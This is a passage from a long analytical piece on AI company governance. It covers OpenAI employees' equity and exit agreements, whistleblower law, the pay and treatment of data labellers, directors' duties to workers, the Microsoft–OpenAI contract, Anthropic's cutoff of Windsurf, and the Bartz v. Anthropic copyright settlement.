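OpenAI's researchers earn high salaries and own shares that may make them rich. Data labellers compare a model's answers, or read violent and sexual text so that ChatGPT can learn to avoid it. Many of them work for contractors and own no shares in OpenAI.

### Paid in shares

OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares, as start-ups usually do, because a young company has little cash and banks rarely lend to it. Employees earn the shares over several years, a process called vesting. Until the company lists on a stock market, employees can generally sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. In February 2024 the venture capital firm Thrive Capital bought shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. If OpenAI issued no new shares between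 the two valuations, a stake worth $1 million at the first would have been worth about $2.8 million at the second.

These shares make OpenAI's staff what *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* calls "superstakeholders", people whom the company can't do without and who share in its future profits. An employee who receives only a salary usually prefers a stable employer, because she may lose her job if a gamble fails and earns nothing extra if it succeeds. Owning shares gives her a reason to want the company to take the gamble. AI researchers also have little fear of unemployment, since rivals compete to hire them.

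Suppose an early release has a 60% chance of doubling OpenAI's value and a 40% chance of halving it. A researcher with $2 million in shares gains $800,000 on average. A labeller who earns $5,000 a year, owns no shares and would lose the work if the company's value halved loses $2,000 on average. Both work on the same model, but on this decision the researcher's interests are much closer to an investor's than to the labeller's.

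### The agreements that leavers had to sign

Staff who acted together in 2023 got Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive, but an employee leaving OpenAI alone had much less power. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had asked departing employees since at least 2017 to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares that had already vested, or the chance to sell them. Because OpenAI is unlisted, losing the chance to sell shares is nearly as bad as losing the shares themselves. In two cases that Vox reviewed for its May 2024 reports, the departing employee had seven days to sign.

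Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after the press reported the story.

Altman apologised and called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). He said he had not known what was happening. But Business Insider reported that his signature was on the April 2023 incorporation documents that gave the company handling OpenAI's shares sweeping powers over them. Gizmodo added that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had reportedly signed some of the provisions. Executives don't read every clause they sign, so Altman may have been telling the truth, but he was still responsible for a threat made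 in his company's name.

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released most former employees from it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the exception was for "mutual" agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the leaver. According to Quartz, the company told CNBC that it had never taken away vested equity, even from people who refused to sign. That matters to the people who kept their shares, but the threat could still have silenced those who signed, since they could not have known that OpenAI would never act on it. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI would let current and former staff take part in its share sales on equal terms, which removed the other threat.

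### A right to warn

Eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind then published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that staff are among the few people who can hold AI companies accountable while governments lack effective oversight of them. They doubted that unusual corporate structures, such as OpenAI's, would be enough. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

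They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- Make no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and don't punish critics through their vested pay.
- Provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Let staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Don't retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

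The last commitment is the most demanding for a company, because an employee may misjudge a risk and publish something that helps a rival or a thief. The signatories partly answered this objection by accepting that once an adequate anonymous process exists, staff should use it first. OpenAI had announced a new Safety and Security Committee a week before the letter, but VentureBeat noted that many of its members were already on OpenAI's board. An employee with a complaint about the board would have had little reason to trust the committee.

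### What the law protects

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but the signatories feared dangerous conduct that was still legal. California responded in September 2025 with SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee may now report a breach of SB 53, such as a large developer misleading the public about its safety measures or failing to report a serious incident. Only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, may report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. This definition could cover much of a company's staff or only a handful of specialists, and a court may have to decide. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing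 who qualifies.

The danger must also threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and it must arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon. A flaw that led a chatbot to encourage hundreds of suicides, one at a time, would probably not meet California's test, since each death would be a separate incident. In New York, by contrast, an employee can report a serious danger to one person.

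In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. If she had reported a danger that SB 53 covers, the law would have shifted the burden of proof to OpenAI. Children's safety seems to fall outside its definition of catastrophe, so she would probably have had to show that she had reported a breach of the law.

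SB 53 usefully requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who complained and inform the board every quarter. Luskin (2025), a critic of the law, also welcomes the duty to post employees' rights in the workplace. But the state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, or 0.002% of the $500 million in revenue that makes a developer "large". The prospect of paying damages deters retaliation better, and courts can also award legal fees to employees who win. The law protects employees who report to managers or public authorities, but not those who, like Kokotajlo, want to warn the public.

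SB 53 also leaves out contractors, even though AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. A federal bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would cover independent contractors as well as current and former employees, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Twenty-two groups have backed it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and it was referred to a committee the same day. In June 2026, WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* listed no later action.

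### The people who label the data

The best-known case of harm to AI labellers began in Kenya in late 2021. OpenAI needed people to label examples of violent, hateful and sexual text so that it could train a filter to recognise them. It hired Sama, an American outsourcing company with staff in Nairobi. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that about three dozen workers had done the labelling and took home $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. At $2 an hour, a labeller working 2,000 hours a year would need almost 500 years to earn what Kokotajlo put at risk.

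Workers told *Time* that they read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some of them describing child abuse, torture and suicide. One man said he had recurring visions of a scene he had read, and called the work torture. Sama disputed the number of passages, saying the quota was 70. It also said that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors. It offered counselling, though workers said the sessions were rare and unhelpful.

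OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for the workers' pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to the material. It also defended the work by saying that filtering out such material protects ChatGPT's users. That is true, and somebody probably had to read the text, but it doesn't explain why the workers had so little protection.

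Sama ended the contracts in February 2022, eight months early, after a related project involved collecting illegal images. Although Sama refused the work on ethical grounds, its decision left most of the labellers in lower-paid work and some without jobs.

Workers and companies have since argued over who the employer is. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that moderators who had reviewed Facebook posts for Sama could sue Meta, which said it did not employ them. In January 2025 six American contractors sued Scale AI, a large labelling company, over psychological harm from disturbing tasks. Scale AI replied that it warned people about sensitive content, let them opt out at any time and offered wellness programmes.

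Labellers have also begun to organise. Kenyan workers founded the Data Labelers Association, and in April 2025 unions from several countries met in Nairobi to form a global alliance of content moderators. Labellers have much less power than OpenAI's engineers, because a company can move labelling to another country far more easily than it can replace its research staff.

### Experts by the hour

As models improved, companies needed people who could judge a diagnosis or a legal argument, and pay rose. Mercor, which supplies such experts, said in 2025 that it paid more than 30,000 contractors an average of over $85 an hour.

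| | OpenAI researcher | Mercor expert | Sama labeller, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal position | Employee | Independent contractor | Employee of a supplier |
| Pay | Salary and shares | Over $85 an hour on average | $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax, by *Time*'s account |
| If the work ends | Rivals are hiring | May return to another profession | Lower-paid work or none |
| Covered by SB 53? | Yes | Only if a court finds that the expert is really an employee | No |

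High pay doesn't bring security. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project that about 5,000 contractors had worked on, many for $21 an hour, and offered them similar work at $16. A doctor could turn that down and return to medicine, but someone who depended on the project might have had to accept.

A degree does not guarantee workers a say in their conditions either. *Wired* reported in September 2025 that the contractor GlobalLogic had dismissed more than 200 people who evaluated Google's AI products, many of them with advanced degrees. Some said they had been arguing over pay and conditions and trying to organise, and two complained to the US labour board that their dismissals were unlawful. Google replied that the workers were employed by GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their working conditions, and that Google audits suppliers against a code of conduct.

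Google's reply describes the contracts accurately. It also shows how a company can keep every promise to its "workers" while leaving out many of the people whose labour it uses. Promises to pay staff fairly, train them and ask their opinion usually cover only employees. The surveys Guiso and colleagues used to measure companies' integrity also covered only full-time employees. A company's record as an employer may even improve if it moves its worst jobs to a contractor.

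AI companies sometimes have good reasons to outsource data labelling. A specialist may run a labelling office better than an AI company would, and some contractors prefer to choose their own hours. But a company that sets the budget and the deadline has a large influence on working conditions, whoever pays the workers. It could use its purchasing contracts to set a minimum wage and a daily limit on disturbing material, and pay for independent counselling.

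### What directors owe staff whom AI replaces

Employees of other companies face a related problem when their employer buys an AI system that can do their job. Ahern (2026), in *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence*, asks how far directors in common law countries may take those employees' interests into account. The law in each country falls into one of four groups.

| Model | Examples | What directors may or must do for employees |
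|---|---|---|
| Shareholder primacy | Australia, Ireland, South Africa | May consider them, though the statute doesn't mention them |
| Enlightened shareholder value | United Kingdom | Must "have regard to" them while promoting the company's success for its shareholders |
| Stakeholder-friendly | Canada, New Zealand | May consider them, as the statute expressly says |
| Stakeholder value | India | Must act in the interests of the company, employees, shareholders and community, in no stated order |

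All four statutes allow directors to consider employees' interests before replacing them, but none clearly puts employees first. India's comes closest to treating employees and shareholders as equals, though it gives no rule for settling conflicts between them. New Zealand's government has proposed removing its provision.

Employees can seldom enforce these duties, though South Africa lets unions sue on a company's behalf and a Canadian court may allow any "proper person" to do so. In Britain, Ahern expects a decision to be safe from challenge if the minutes record even a cursory discussion of employees. Employment law protects them more, for example by requiring fair procedures for choosing whom to dismiss, but a dismissal is not unfair merely because an AI tool replaces the worker.

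Ahern therefore urges directors to do more than the law requires by consulting staff early, retraining those they can and treating the rest with dignity. Ahern's main reason is that mistreating staff damages morale and a company's reputation. Commonwealth Bank of Australia admitted it had made mistakes and had to reverse its plan to replace 45 call-centre workers with a chatbot that one of them had spent years helping to train.

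This is good advice for a bank whose customers read the news, but it protects workers less well because it depends on somebody noticing. If the bank had instead ended a contract with an overseas call centre, the 45 workers would have been another company's employees, and their story might never have reached the papers.

### Workers on the board

In large German companies, employees elect some members of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. They generally choose a third of the members in companies with more than 500 staff and half in those with more than 2,000. Where employees choose half the members, the shareholders' side can normally still win because it can choose the chair, who has a second vote in a tie.

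Supporters argue that worker directors bring knowledge from the shop floor and make it safer for staff to learn skills that only one company needs. This fits Blair and Stout's view of the board as protecting everyone who contributes to the company. Critics fear slow decisions, higher wages and managers who put off necessary job cuts. Bebchuk and Tallarita doubt that stakeholders' representatives would achieve much on a board that also has to serve shareholders.

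Evidence on worker directors is mixed. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found in 2004 that German companies whose workers held half the board seats traded at a 31% discount to those whose workers held a third. But companies that must give workers half the seats are larger, so other differences may explain the discount. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, uses a better comparison. A 1994 reform removed the one-third rule for newly founded stock corporations but kept it for slightly older ones. They found that worker directors did not raise wages, and that companies with them invested more. So critics who fear for investors and supporters who hope for gains for workers both seem to overestimate the effect of giving workers a third of the seats.

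Britain chose a milder approach. Its corporate governance code suggests appointing a director from the workforce, setting up an advisory panel or assigning a non-executive director to listen to staff, and it lets companies do something else if they explain why.

OpenAI's staff defeated the board in 2023 without holding any seats on it, so giving them board seats would have added to the power of people who were already strong. Staff with valuable shares might also elect directors who favour fast growth, as the superstakeholder theory predicts. Anthropic's non-founder employees have their own class of shares, Class E, but it carries votes only on certain matters.

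The German system wouldn't help most labellers either. Employees of an outside contractor generally have no vote at the company that buys their work. Germany also excludes staff at foreign subsidiaries from these elections, a rule the European Court of Justice upheld in 2017. A labeller in Nairobi who worked for a subsidiary of a Munich company would therefore have no vote for the parent company's supervisory board.

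## Partners: Microsoft and OpenAI, Windsurf, and the authors of training books

Some partners have far more power than a data labeller, who can do little when a contractor ends her project. Microsoft could have halted OpenAI in 2023 by cutting off its access to servers. Windsurf, a coding software start-up, had less power. It paid Anthropic for access to Claude, but it needed Claude far more than Anthropic needed its money. The authors whose books Anthropic copied to train Claude had no bargaining power at first, because Anthropic never asked for their permission.

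### Microsoft's contract with OpenAI

Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, rents computing power to it, sells OpenAI's models to its customers, and competes with ChatGPT through an assistant called Copilot. In its 2024 annual report, Microsoft listed OpenAI among its competitors.

Under the early terms, OpenAI ran its models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and no other cloud company could sell them. OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue, reportedly 20%, and Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned by reselling the models. But Microsoft would have no right to use artificial general intelligence (AGI) if OpenAI built it, and OpenAI's board would decide when it had. The clause was supposed to keep the most powerful systems under the charity's control.

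By 2025 each company had leverage over the other. OpenAI's directors could end a Microsoft right worth billions of dollars by declaring that OpenAI had reached AGI, a claim outsiders would have struggled to check. Microsoft could hold up OpenAI's plan to become a public benefit corporation, which needed Microsoft's agreement. The companies agreed on new terms in October 2025 and changed them again on 27 April 2026, when Microsoft (2026) published a summary.

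| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | OpenAI commits to buying $250 billion more of Azure's services; Microsoft gives up its right of first refusal on new orders | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |
| Sales through other clouds | Not for the interface that lets other companies build on OpenAI's models | Allowed for every product, though products "ship first on Azure" |
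| Microsoft's licence to models and products | To 2032, including models built after AGI | To 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until an expert panel confirms AGI | The same percentage through 2030, whatever the technology can do, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from reselling | None |

The second change ended a dispute about Amazon. OpenAI had signed a $50 billion cloud agreement with Amazon, and Quartz (2026) cites reports that Microsoft considered suing both companies for infringing its exclusive rights. OpenAI's head of revenue, Denise Dresser, had told staff in a memo that the original partnership limited the company's ability to reach business customers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes a settlement in which Microsoft gave up exclusivity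 in exchange for no longer paying OpenAI a share of its resales. Microsoft's shares fell by about 3% on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*, so investors may have thought that OpenAI got the better deal.

The companies could still disagree, because they did not define "first on Azure", as Index.vn points out. The phrase could mean months of exclusive sales or only a place among the first sellers. If OpenAI released a model on Azure in the morning and on Amazon's cloud in the afternoon, Microsoft might feel cheated but have no valid claim.

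### A supplier that needs its customer

OpenAI has become much more important to Microsoft since 2023. Prior (2026) reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its arrangements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and that OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that year. In the next three months, Microsoft earned another $10 billion from OpenAI. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that this was 11% of Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox. An analysis described in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) attributes about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI.

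OpenAI still plans to buy the additional $250 billion of Azure services, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). At $10 billion a quarter, the purchase would take more than six years. Microsoft has to build data centres long before it receives most of the money, so it would suffer badly if OpenAI ran short of cash. Microsoft has begun to spread its risk. It added Claude to Copilot in September 2025 and agreed two months later to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

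Fair dealing between two companies like these requires little more than honoring their contract and saying openly when they want to change it. Each had good lawyers and something the other needed, so neither needs much sympathy for the terms it accepted.

People outside the partnership have more reason to complain. A business that kept its data on Amazon's cloud had to use a second supplier or do without OpenAI's models, because of an agreement it had no part in. The AGI clause was supposed to protect the public, but OpenAI traded away much of it in negotiations with Microsoft, an investor, whose licence now covers models built after AGI. The change may do no harm, and two attorneys general were reviewing OpenAI's reorganisation at the time.

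### Windsurf loses Claude

In spring 2025 Windsurf sold a code editor that let programmers ask an AI model to write or correct software, and many of them chose Claude. Reports then appeared that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models "with less than five days of notice". DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude* quotes him as worrying that the cutoff would harm many others in the industry.

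The American Bazaar notes that users could still reach Claude through Windsurf if they opened their own Anthropic account and paid Anthropic directly. But Windsurf could no longer include Claude in its subscription.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. The main one was OpenAI's reported purchase of Windsurf, because he thought it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI (Zeff, *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf*, 2025). He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for lasting partnerships (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025).

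Both reasons are sensible. No company has a general duty to supply its largest competitor, and the owner of a coding tool can learn a lot about how programmers use the models inside it. But van Klinken (2025), in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic*, pointed out that Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew.

OpenAI's deal to buy Windsurf lapsed in July, reportedly in part because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft would have given Microsoft access to Windsurf's technology. Google hired Mohan and some of his colleagues in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Cognition, which makes the Devin coding agent, bought what was left of Windsurf and got its access to Claude back. Anthropic had cut off a customer over a sale that never happened. If it had waited for the sale to close, it would have spent a few weeks supplying a company that might have joined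 a rival.

### When the supplier sells a rival product

Anthropic had another possible motive, because it had launched its own coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. A model maker can have a financial reason to favor its own tool over an outside one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outside tool charges each user $20 a month and pays the model maker $12 of it, while the computing power for each user costs the model maker $6. The model maker earns $6 a month from each user of the outside tool, but would earn $14 if that user bought its own tool at the same price.

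If the model maker cuts off the outside tool, it gains $8 for each user who switches to its own product and loses $6 for each who switches to a different model. So the cut-off is profitable if more than 43% of users switch to the model maker's product. When computing power is scarce, the cut-off is profitable even if hardly any users do, because the model maker can sell the spare capacity to someone else at the same price.

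The shortage Kaplan described therefore doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since a company loses least by dropping a competitor when capacity is short. The shortage explains why Anthropic had to turn somebody away, but not why it had to be Windsurf, when Anthropic could have reduced every large customer's allowance a little instead.

The calculation leaves out how other customers would react. Makers of coding tools that see a competitor lose access to its model in five days will make sure they can switch to another one, and may build less on Claude. A model maker could also favour its own tool less openly, by charging outsiders more, giving them a new model a month late or setting tighter limits on their use. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, so outsiders would find it hard to prove unfair treatment.

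A similar dispute followed in 2026. Anthropic's monthly subscriptions include a large amount of Claude Code use for much less than the same work would cost through a pay-as-you-go account. Makers of other tools, including the open-source OpenCode, had found ways to run them on these subscriptions, but Anthropic blocked those tools in January. In April it gave users about a day's notice that subscriptions would no longer cover OpenClaw, a popular AI agent whose creator had recently joined OpenAI.

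Anthropic argued that outside tools put a heavy load on its systems and that it had never designed its subscriptions for them. Its terms already prohibited much of this use, so the toolmakers had a weaker complaint than Windsurf, which had been buying access openly. A company may also sell its own product at a discount, but the discount makes it very hard for an independent tool to compete at the same price, however good the tool is.

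A business that builds its product around a model relies on an implicit contract that no court would enforce. Anthropic wanted developers to build on Claude and held its first conference for them in May 2025, shortly before it cut off Windsurf. This gave developers reason to expect enough warning to find another supplier, though it wasn't a promise to supply every developer forever.

A company therefore mainly owes a partner in Windsurf's position advance notice. Ninety days, for example, would give a small company time to test another model and tell its customers. The supplier could make an exception to the notice period for fraud or a security threat. It could also say in advance when it would refuse to supply a competitor, so that a start-up considering a sale to OpenAI would know the risk. But a start-up that rents a model for a year has no good claim to help run the company that made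 it.

### What the court decided in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Authors have a different complaint, since they never chose to deal with the AI companies. Anthropic downloaded millions of books from the pirate sites LibGen and PiLiMi in 2021 and 2022. According to the US Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, the company later bought printed books in bulk, mostly second-hand, tore off the bindings and scanned the pages. The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024.

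In his *Order on Fair Use* of June 2025, Judge William Alsup had to decide which of these copies were fair use, the exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. Barry Sookman (2025) reproduces his conclusions:

- Using the books to train Claude was fair use because it was "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it served a very different purpose from the originals.
- Scanning books that Anthropic had bought was also fair use. Each scan replaced a printed copy, and Anthropic did not pass the scans on.
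- Anthropic had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies.

Alsup doubted that anyone could excuse pirating a book they could have bought, even to train a model and delete the copy at once. But he didn't have to settle that point, because Anthropic had kept pirated copies even after deciding never to train on them again, as he noted in a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025).

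Both sides could claim a victory. Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* explains that the decision on training applies only to the three named authors. Other judges need not follow it. Two days after the decision, another judge in the same district ruled for Meta in a similar case. But he thought training on copyrighted books without payment would often be unlawful, because a flood of machine-written books could ruin the market for human-written ones.

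If Alsup is right about training, Anthropic could lawfully buy a used paperback for a few dollars, scan it and train on it without the author earning anything, because writers get no royalty on second-hand sales. Anthropic can reply that authors have never been paid when someone learns from a used book, though no human reader can learn from millions of books and then write for millions of people at once.

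### $3,000 a book

Alsup let the authors and publishers sue over the piracy as a group and set a trial for December 2025. The law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work when the infringement is wilful. Damages for the 482,460 works eventually covered would have totalled between $362 million and $72 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* says that losing at trial could have bankrupted the company.

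Anthropic settled in August 2025 for $1.5 billion, the largest known recovery in a copyright case, and agreed to destroy the pirated files. Its deputy general counsel, Aparna Sridhar, told Fortune (2025) that the court had found the company's approach to training was fair use and that the settlement would resolve the "remaining legacy claims".

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. In her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), she reasoned that the authors might have lost at trial and received nothing. Anthropic had also asked an appeals court to stop them from suing as a group, and few writers could have afforded to sue alone. Under the settlement, rightsholders give up claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, but they can still sue over Claude's output and over anything Anthropic did on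 or after 25 August 2025.

By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of the list. The *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) from Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about bad deals, puts the final sum at $1.378 billion after $101.6 million in legal fees and about $21 million in other costs. That comes to $3,127 for each claimed work. The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million in fees.

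The first payments, of $2,203.56 per work, went out in the week of 23 November. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November brought forward its last instalment of $450 million. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, expects that instalment by about 19 December. Owners who disagree about how to divide the money for a work will be paid later, according to the Bartz v. Anthropic settlement site. Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two law firms have appealed for a share of the attorneys' fees. A class member has also appealed against the settlement's terms.

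The settlement is generous by the usual standard for those it covers, since the most common award in copyright cases is $750. But Anthropic's pirated collections held about seven million works, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), and only about 7% of them were eligible. Most of the others had not been registered in time with the US Copyright Office, which is a condition for the damages the authors were seeking. The court therefore had a legal reason to exclude these works, but Anthropic had copied them in the same way. Some writers lost their payment because a publisher forgot to file a form. Macmillan has offered to compensate its own authors for this mistake.

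Publishers also benefited, because they split the payment equally with the author on most books still in print. Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles on the list, stood to receive about $21 million. Publishers can fairly say that their contracts usually divide such awards equally, and that they invested in the books too. Wizards of the Coast, which publishes *Dungeons & Dragons*, is nevertheless giving its share of about $1.2 million to the writers.

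The sum may not deter other companies much. It was roughly 30% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in August 2025, but only about eight days' revenue by the third quarter of 2026. As with xAI's turbines, a company that expects to grow this fast may find it cheaper to act first and pay later.

### Paying for permission

Some AI companies have bought licences instead. News Corp, which owns the *Wall Street Journal*, agreed in May 2024 to let OpenAI use its journalism, in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. A year later the *New York Times*, which was suing OpenAI, licensed its work to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year. Large news publishers can get such terms because they produce the fresh articles that chatbots need every day and can afford to sue, neither of which is true of a novelist with one book from 1998.

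The closest comparison with Bartz is an offer HarperCollins made to some of its non-fiction authors in November 2024. An AI company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay $5,000 a title to train on the book for three years, and the author would get half, or $2,500. Authors could refuse, and at least one did so publicly. By comparison, an author whose publisher takes half would receive about $1,560 a book from the Anthropic settlement. HarperCollins therefore asked authors first and offered them more, though the licence covered future use by one company, while the settlement compensated for past copying.

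A publisher can license an author's work for AI training without asking the author. In May 2024 Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, announced a deal giving Microsoft access to its content for an initial $10 million. Many academics learned of it from the news and complained that they had no chance to opt out. The publisher probably had the legal right to sell access, because scholars often sign over their copyright. But they had signed to get their research published, in most cases long before anyone was buying text to train chatbots.

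AI companies object that asking millions of authors for permission is impractical, and that a rule requiring it would favour the richest developers. The first objection is weaker now that the administrators of the Anthropic settlement have sent notice to more than 500,000 possible claimants, covering 99.5% of the listed works. Musicians have long used collecting societies, which license many people's work at once and divide the fees. Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency announced plans in 2025 for a similar licence for AI training. A collecting society could offer authors a simple way to refuse, and bargain over the price for those who agree. That would give a single novelist some of the bargaining power News Corp already has, without giving anyone a seat on an AI company's board.
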